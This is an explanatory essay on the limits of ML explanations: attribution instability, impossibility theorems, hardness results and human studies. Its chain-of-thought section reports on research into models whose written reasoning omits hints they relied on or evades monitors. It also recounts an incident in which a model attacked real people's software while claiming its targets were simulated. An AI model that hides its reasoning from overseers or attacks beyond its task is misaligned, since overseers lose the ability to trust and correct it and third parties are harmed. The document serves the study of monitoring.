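Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that no full set of readable rules for a language model can exist, because it would be an expert system, the kind of rule-based program that was popular in the 1980s, and expert systems are weaker than language models. The rules people managed to write by hand were weaker, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be, or that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones nobody can explain.

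### Faithfulness against stability

A second conflict arises when many different models, together called a Rashomon set, predict almost equally well. Rudin considers a large Rashomon set an advantage because it may contain a simple model. But it is a problem for anyone who wants stable explanations, because retraining can replace one model in the set with another.

Suppose the lender measures income and debt in steps, where one step is the typical distance from the average, and counts a lower debt ratio as a step up. People with higher incomes tend to have lower debt ratios, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The best possible model adds 6 points for each step in either feature, and its squared error averages 100. Two training runs produce slightly different models:

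- Model A adds 7 points per step for income and 5 for debt.
- Model B adds 5 points per step for income and 7 for debt.

Both models have an average squared error of 100.4, so the lender has no reason to prefer one. An applicant who is a step below average on both features loses 12 points under either model. Most of that loss comes from her income under model A and from her debt under model B.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and full all at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies more on the first, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and full if it orders every pair of features.

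A full ranking must put either income or debt first. If it puts income first, it must do so for both models, because it is stable. But model B relies more on debt, so the ranking is not faithful to model B. If the ranking puts debt first, it is not faithful to model A.

The proof assumes only that training can produce two models that order the features differently. Caraker and colleagues call it deliberately simple and compare it to Arrow's theorem about voting. They also checked their proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and found two inconsistencies they had missed while translating their wider theory into Lean. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but experiments are needed to establish whether the assumption holds for a particular lender's models.

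If two correlated features are interchangeable and training is random but treats them alike, each must come first half the time, which is what Caraker and colleagues mean when they call the ranking a coin flip. Income and debt are rarely interchangeable. If the best weights were 9 for income and 3 for debt, a model would have to move both to 6 for the features to tie. That would add 18 to the squared error if the features were uncorrelated, 3.6 at a correlation of 0.8, and 0.9 at a correlation of 0.95. Correlation reduces the error that a reversal adds, but one feature can still be far enough ahead to stay first in almost every run.

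Training that always gives the same answer also avoids the problem. A linear scorecard has a unique solution, so retraining it on the same records produces the same weights. The lender would still get different weights from a new set of borrowers.

### How large the instability is

Caraker and colleagues estimate how unevenly a single boosted-tree model, which adds up many small trees built in sequence, treats two equally useful features. The first tree uses one of the features and captures the information they share. If their correlation is ρ, a share 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variation is left for later trees, so the first feature should look 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other. At ρ = 0.8, that ratio is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so out of 100 trees, about 74 would use the first feature and 26 the second.

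This formula rests on several simplifying assumptions and does not closely match measurements. The table gives the ratio that Caraker and colleagues found on artificial data, averaged over 30 training runs per setting.

| Size of each tree | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Three levels | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Six levels | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Ten levels | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
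| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula's result is two to four times too high, and Caraker and colleagues describe it as a guide to the order of magnitude only. The ratio also depends on the kind of model. Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, where the trees train independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Two features in a forest can still swap ranks, but this matters less when their importances are nearly equal.

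Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68 percent. They think the true share is higher, because the survey would often have missed moderate instability. The figure counts datasets, so it does not give the chance that a particular pair of features will swap. In one of their tests on artificial data, correlated features swapped in 16 to 19 percent of comparisons between models, well below the 50 percent expected from random ordering.

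### What an average over many models explains

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up the full ranking. Their method, DASH, trains many models that differ only in their random starting points and averages each feature's importance across them. When the averages are too close to separate, it reports a tie. Across models A and B, income and debt both average 6, so they tie. In the test on artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the rate of swaps to between 3 and 4 percent.

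To keep swaps to 5 percent, the lender needs about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features and σ is how much that gap typically varies from run to run. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair of features in a well-known breast cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120.

The average describes what models trained this way tend to rely on. This is useful to a scientist studying what predicts repayment, or to a regulator assessing the lender's training procedure. But the lender makes its decisions with one model. If that is model A, income counts for more than debt, and an applicant who is told that they tie has been told something false about the model that refused her. Caraker and colleagues give DASH a perfect faithfulness score within such a pair only because their measure counts wrong orderings, and a tie does not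 order the two features.

They distinguish explaining one model from explaining a whole class of models, and they recommend reporting a deployed model's own attributions with a warning about instability. The lender could also make decisions with the average of its models, so that the explanation and the decision come from the same source. The average of A and B adds 6 points per step for each feature, so the tie is then true of the model making the decisions. The lender could do this, but it would have to run every model for every applicant.

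Instability may not be a fault in an explanation of a single decision. If the lender retrains and replaces model A with model B, the main reason for a refusal changes because the model has changed, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. A feature ranking from one model should not be read as a fact about borrowers. Caraker and colleagues apply the same point to audits for discrimination, where the importance of a feature that stands in for race might depend on the training run. They conclude that such audits are unreliable, which is true for claims about the lender's method in general. An auditor who examines the one model in use can still establish what that model does.

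### What attributions cannot reveal about a change

Some attributions fail at a common task even when the model stays the same. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods with two properties. Additivity means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some comparison group. Linearity means that, if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. Two popular methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, have both properties.

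The theorem concerns questions about what would happen if one feature changed, such as whether a raise would improve the applicant's score. No one can use these attributions alone to answer such questions with a guarantee of doing better than random guessing if two conditions hold. The class of possible models must include models whose curves bend in enough places, as the class of ordinary neural networks does, and the comparison group must include people outside the range of changes in question.

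Two additive models illustrate the proof. They differ only in the points they give for incomes between $56,000 and $64,000. Straight lines connect the point values shown.

| Income (thousands) | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in model C | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Points in model D | 28 | 31 | 30 | 29 | 32 |

If the comparison group's incomes are spread evenly across this range, the differences cancel and the average is the same for both models. The refused applicant earns $60,000, which scores 30 points in both models. Any additive and linear method must therefore give her income the same attribution in both, which is −5 if the average is 35 points. But a $2,000 raise would increase her score by a point in model C and reduce it by a point in model D.

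Anyone who sees only the −5 has to give the same answer for both models. If they guess at random, with odds that make them right 70 percent of the time about model C, they will be right only 30 percent of the time about model D. Two models can also have different attributions but respond identically to a raise. If the lender gave more points to people who earn over $200,000, the average would go up and the applicant's attribution would go down, but the model would score incomes near hers as it did before.

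A positive attribution therefore does not imply that more of the feature would raise the output, nor does a zero attribution imply that the feature has no effect. People do draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The guarantee is for the worst case, and real models may behave better than model D. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this with experiments on eight datasets, where the attributions also gave wrong answers on average. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods work well. The slope of the output is also reliable for very small changes in the input. Caraker and colleagues misstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that additivity and linearity are incompatible,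 since Shapley values have both.

The remedy is to run the model on the changed facts, as counterfactual explanations already do. A single run at an income of 62 thousand answers the question that the attribution could not. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs of this kind can outperform more elaborate attribution methods once someone has specified exactly what they want to know.

### Explanations that take too long to compute

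A good explanation may exist but take too much computation to find. Much of the research on this problem concerns sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts that guarantee a decision whatever the other facts are. Suppose nobody who applies to the lender earns more than 120 thousand dollars. The refused applicant, with her income of 60 thousand and debt ratio of 35 percent, could score at most 49 even if she had never paid late, so those two facts are a sufficient reason for her refusal. No single fact or other pair of facts is sufficient.

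With three features, anyone can check all eight sets of facts. Larger models have far too many sets for that, so researchers ask whether a quicker method exists. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. No such method exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Barceló and other researchers proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for a decision tree and harder still for a neural network (recounted in Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*). Finding the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse a decision is tractable for a tree but NP-hard for a network.

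*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to models that vote together. In the table, "hard" means no tractable method exists under standard assumptions.

| Task, for one decision | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Many trees, or two or more linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that some facts guarantee it | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
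| Find the fewest facts that guarantee it | Hard | Tractable | Hard |
| Find the fewest facts whose change could reverse it | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Count how often some facts lead to it | Tractable | Hard | Hard |
| Calculate Shapley values | Tractable | Hard | Hard |

Neither a tree nor a linear classifier is easier to explain in every row, so even in this narrow mathematical sense a model can be called "interpretable" only for a stated task. The entry for Shapley values is about explaining a classifier's decision, whereas the scorecard's values took one line of arithmetic each because they divided up the score. A classifier outputs only "approve" or "refuse", and to divide up that answer the software has to count how many combinations of facts fall on each side of the cut-off. A lender can avoid this difficulty by explaining the score instead of the decision.

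Combining just two linear classifiers makes every task in the table hard. With a small number of decision trees, several kinds of explanation stay tractable, but finding the fewest facts that guarantee a decision is hard even for one tree. Making the trees smaller does not help if there are many of them.

Sufficient reasons that hold for every possible applicant often include so many facts that they are useless, so researchers also study reasons that hold with, say, 95 percent probability. Bassan and colleagues (2026) compare finding such a reason for one person with finding features that usually settle the decision, averaged over everyone in a dataset. The averaged version is tractable for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. Finding a reason for one person is NP-hard even for a decision tree, and even when the reason doesn't have to be the smallest possible, only one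 from which no facts can be dropped.

The difference arises because an extra fact can weaken the case for one person's decision. An applicant might be refused with an income of $100,000, a debt ratio of 80 percent and three late payments. Most people with three late payments are refused, but a smaller share are among those who also earn $100,000, so adding her income makes the refusal less certain. A program that drops facts one at a time can therefore stop too early. On average across all applicants, adding a feature never makes the decisions harder to predict, so the same search works.

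These results describe the worst case as the number of features grows. A lender whose model uses 20 features has about a million sets to check, which a computer can do. For the hard tasks with many features, the lender can use estimates, as the usual software for Shapley values does, but it should report how uncertain they are.

### When several explanations are equally correct

Even a tractable search may have more than one answer. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model with n features can have around 2ⁿ/√n sets of features that each settle its decisions often enough and contain nothing unnecessary. For 30 features, that is well over a hundred million sets. Whoever runs the search picks one of them, perhaps without knowing the others exist.

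Circuits inside a network can have the same problem. Suppose an applicant would score 51 and be approved if there were no penalty for strain. The lender's network contains two copies of the unit that measures strain, and each takes off 2 points, so she scores 47 and is refused. If a researcher deletes one copy, her score rises to 49 and she is still refused, so that copy appears unnecessary and the remaining one seems to be the whole explanation. If the researcher had deleted the other copy first, the explanation would have been the reverse, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

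A stricter test would help in this case, because a circuit that has to reproduce the score of 47 and not just the refusal must contain both copies. So a claim to have found "the" circuit for a behaviour depends on what the circuit had to reproduce. A researcher can make the claim more credible by searching again in a different order and reporting any other circuits found. The search is also hard, and Bassan and colleagues cite work on circuits by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham among the evidence that explanations usually become harder to compute as models become more complex.

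### Partial explanations with a known error

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should stop asking for completely faithful explanations of large models and instead explain the parts that matter for a given use. The other theorems also allow this approach, as long as whoever gives the explanation says what question it answers and measures how often it is wrong.

Measuring the error does not require access to the model's internals. Suppose the lender describes its network with a short list of rules and compares the two on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. If they agree every time, the lender can be 95 percent confident that the rules disagree with the network for fewer than three applicants in a thousand. This figure applies only to people like those in the sample, and because it is an average, it is of little use for judging any one of them. But the lender can check a particular applicant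 by running both the rules and the network and comparing the results.

It can test stability in a similar way, by training the model 25 times and counting how often a statement remains true. Some statements remain true more often than others. "One step more income would add 7 points" is true of model A and false of model B. "One step up in both income and debt would add 12 points" is true of both, because it gives the combined effect of the two correlated features without dividing it between them.

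The refused applicant could receive a sentence such as "With your income and debt ratio, we would have refused you even if you had never paid late." This is short and exactly true of the scorecard, but it may not be stable. Without the late payments, she would have been only one point below the cut-off, and a slightly different scorecard might have approved her. If the sentence were true of only 13 of 25 retrained models, she would have good reason to clear her late payments and apply again.

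## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Many language models write out a series of steps before they answer. This written reasoning, also called chain of thought, seems to be the easiest form of transparency to use, because an auditor can read it without the model's weights, a replacement network or special software. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a language model that reads each applicant's file. The model writes about the refused applicant, "Her debts are high for her income and she has paid late twice, so the risk is too great", and then answers "refuse".

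A model's written reasoning could sound reasonable without describing how the model reached its answer, as Lipton warned about text explanations. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* left open how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". But written reasoning comes before the answer, so the model can use it to produce the answer. A loan officer who works out a sum on paper leaves a record of part of her calculation. If she decides at a glance and then fills in the reasons on a form, those reasons may not show how she decided. A language model can do either, and the text may look the same in both cases.

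### Text a model needs and text that only accompanies the answer

Language models can solve some problems only by writing out intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that this follows from the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the text the model has already written.

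Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and each of a model's 50 layers can carry out one step. The model can complete 50 steps before it has to write down an intermediate result, so it needs at least three such results to reach the answer. The text serves as its working memory. Korbak and colleagues think people can usually understand such text because models learn to write from human language. They do not think it must contain everything relevant, since a model could write down some of its reasoning and do the rest in its layers.

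On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, without needing it to reach the answer. Weighing three facts about a loan applicant takes few steps, so the lender's model could settle on a refusal first and write suitable reasons afterwards. Dhoot found this difference between easier and harder problems in eleven models when repeating an experiment by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out their work when a hint required real computation.

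### Testing reasoning with a hint

The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint that changes the answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the answer in the hint.
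4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it for 50 of them, the rate is 25 percent.

Young recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggestions in a prompt changed models' answers, though the models' reasoning never mentioned the suggestions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more often but mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

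Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, though a few of these changes may have been chance, because a model switching answers at random would pick the suggested one about a third of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. For example, one model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 percent and another of the same size scored 81.0 percent.

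The rates also depended on the grading method. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. The table gives the percentage of switches that each method counted as acknowledged.

| What the hint referred to | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then three models |
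|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion moves from second-lowest to highest, probably because models often mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds. A word search counts that mention, but a grader looking for reliance does not. The wording of the hints also affects the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier rate, and Young attributes the rise partly to more explicit hints. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the hint and the grading method used to measure it.

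People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who also see its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. These keyword counts measure whether the hint was mentioned, not whether the model admitted relying on it. Even so, a lender that keeps the reasoning and sends the applicant only the answer could be withholding the more informative part.

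### Whether omitting a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Reasoning can leave something out and still describe part of what the model did. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test does not distinguish incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. In their experiments on three small models, the test labelled at least 80 percent of cases unfaithful, and they then examined those cases in other ways.

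One method replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked the model for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings and 60 percent of the time in one, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. Another method altered a model's parameters to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the cases that allowed this test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

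Zaman and Srivastava also let each model try the same question many times. If n attempts follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two mentions in ten attempts, the chance for a group of four is 1 − 70/210, or two in three. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 90 percent for groups of 16, while the other two stayed below 50. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

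They take the rise as evidence that models often omit the hint for brevity. But if each attempt has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts will mention it 89 percent of the time. Someone reading the record of a single decision still has a 13 percent chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

Their most useful finding is that a hint can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Suppose a branch manager has written "I would refuse this one" in the applicant's file. The note might lead the model to write at length about her debts, and that reasoning might then lead it to refuse her. The reasoning would faithfully describe the last part of the process but omit the manager's note, which is what she would most want to contest.

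### When readable reasoning becomes less informative

Developers who try to improve a model's written reasoning can make it a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues explain that much of the training of reasoning models rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

That changes if developers also reward reasoning for being short, inoffensive or well argued. Suppose the lender's model sometimes writes, "She lives in a poor neighbourhood, so she is a bad risk." If the lender penalises such sentences in training, the model might stop considering the neighbourhood, or it might only stop writing about it. An auditor reading the text could not tell which had happened. Software trained to write explanations that readers rate highly carries the same risk, but here the training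 could also make a previously informative record unreliable.

Training can put indirect pressure on a model's written reasoning. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Showing the reasoning to the public could have a similar effect, because a developer embarrassed by what users read would have a motive to train the model to write something safer. Although disclosure and faithfulness usually support each other, publishing the reasoning could therefore make it less faithful. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to publish it.

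Leaving the text alone is also risky. If training rewards only the answer, the text doesn't have to stay in ordinary English, and earlier research suggests that models can drift away from it. Korbak and colleagues also accept that some training on the reasoning itself might improve safety enough to justify the loss. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that reasoning could become more faithful and informative early in training that rewards checkable answers, but this depended strongly on the data, including its variety.

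### Models that need to write less

When a model can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, less of that reasoning is available to read. Researchers measure this ability by having a model answer without writing any reasoning, then finding how long a person would typically need for the tasks it gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of tasks and put this time at about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

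OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model did so well on the tasks. At one doubling a year, going from three minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years. The same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a similar jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take such a student up to six minutes.

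OpenAI acknowledged the change when it released the model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Monitorability is the extent to which overseers can catch a system doing something undesirable, so it can be high even when the reasoning is incomplete. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into unmonitorability. In 2025, Pachocki, Korbak and other researchers had asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

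Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues looked for causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models reasoned better without text when their initial training had given them lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) mentions a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers more than once. If the 50-layer model described earlier used its layers four times, it could complete all 200 steps without writing anything.

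Training normally aims to lower perplexity, so the loss of readable reasoning is partly a by-product of making models better. Developers cannot prevent this loss just by being careful about what they reward. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out by default.

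A model's written reasoning is less reassuring if the model can control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, which it considered good news. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase this control. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones, but 凤凰网科技 notes that they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

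These tests show what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. OpenAI likewise says its concerns about Astra come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The evidence therefore suggests that written reasoning offers a weaker guarantee, but does not establish that current models routinely conceal their reasons.

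AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concluded that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), added that some had weakened faster than AISI had expected. Anthropic cited the same kind of decline as a reason to study models' activations for near-term safety work.

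### What an imperfect record can still reveal

Korbak and colleagues value written reasoning, though they never claimed it was complete, because models have often stated plainly in it that they were about to cheat or sabotage a task, and because it can reveal faults in a test, such as when a model remembers the answers. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative.

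An incriminating record is stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose the lender's model refuses 1,000 people, ten of them because of their neighbourhood. Its reasoning mentions the neighbourhood in six of those ten cases and in ten others where it was not the reason for the refusal. An auditor who searches for the word has to examine only 16 files to find six improper refusals, enough to show that the lender has a problem. A clean record lowers the chance that a refusal was improper only from 1 percent, the rate among all 1,000, to about 0.4 percent. If the model learned never to mention neighbourhoods, the search would find none of the ten improper refusals.

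A model's written reasoning can be useful to investigators even when they should not believe it. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation and read what the model wrote (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The written reasoning helped the investigators find this pattern, but if they had believed it, the attack would have looked like an honest mistake.

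If the reasoning raises a suspicion, the lender can check it by running the model again without the manager's note or with a different neighbourhood. Someone must first think of which fact to change, and reading the reasoning is an easy way to get ideas.

How far an auditor can rely on a clean record varies between models, so Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish test results for each model and to consider returning to an earlier version if its reasoning becomes less informative during training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. It also recommends that developers give outsiders access to the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four indicators.

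## Whether people understand and use what they are shown

A scorecard, a counterfactual or a page of written reasoning is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and makes better decisions as a result. Researchers often don't test this. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found user studies for only 20 percent of explanation methods. Existing experiments suggest that predicting what a model will do, relying on it sensibly and noticing its mistakes are separate abilities. A change that improves one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

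### Predicting a model, following it and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

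The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. For each of 12 apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict, a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. They then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately.

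Showing people a simple model's weights also didn't make them more likely to follow good advice. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to accept its predictions. People who saw the two-feature model's weights strayed from its predictions as much as people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, though they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

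To test whether people would notice a model's mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and $1,000 per square foot. The two extra bathrooms therefore added $700,000, almost as much as the entire floor area. People who could see these weights corrected the inflated price less than people who could not.

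The table gives the results of all four experiments. The results for following the model compare the readable two-feature model with the eight-feature black box. A dash means the experiment did not test that outcome.

| Experiment | People | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two visible weights | No difference | Worse with visible weights |
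| 2. Typical US prices | 750 | Best with two visible weights | No difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | – | No difference | No difference |
| 4. Warning about odd apartments | 800 | – | – | Worse with visible weights, unless people saw the warning |

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who changed her estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million had moved half the distance. People moved about as far with the readable model as with the black box, and those who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting the mistake.

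Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. The fourth experiment supports this, because a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, keeping their own estimates close to it, and estimating prices, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

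A loan officer could make the same kind of mistake with the scorecard. If a clerk enters the refused applicant's debt ratio as 3.5 percent instead of 35, her score becomes 40 + 30 − 2.1 − 16 = 51.9, and the lender approves her. An officer who checks the sum will find it correct and may be less likely to ask whether 3.5 percent is plausible for someone who has paid late twice.

These results weaken one argument for readable models, that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. They don't refute it, because the participants were members of the public working quickly with a single linear model. The results also show that a model can be simulatable without leading to better decisions.

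### Explanations across a hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They express the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

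Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to either result. They suggest that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations and more into how to divide the work between people and AI.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent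 of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

The average effect of explanations was near zero, but the studies differed widely, and some explanations may have helped while others did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Opposite effects could also cancel out within a single study if explanations make people more willing to accept both good and bad advice.

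### When a language model explains its answer

Both effects appeared in an experiment with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and noticed that they relied on explanations, looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. They then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's response, which was wrong half the time. The responses included a paragraph of supporting detail, links to sources, both or neither. The supporting detail gave reasons why the answer was true but did not describe how the model had reached it.

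The first two columns of figures show how often people gave the right answer. The last two combine those rates to estimate overall accuracy with a model that is right half the time and with one that is right 90 percent of the time.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall, model right 50% | Overall, model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
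| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones. The best choice therefore depends on the model's reliability, with people doing best with sources alone when the model is right half the time and with both sources and explanations when it is right 90 percent of the time. The last column assumes that people would treat a more reliable model the same way, which they might not. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

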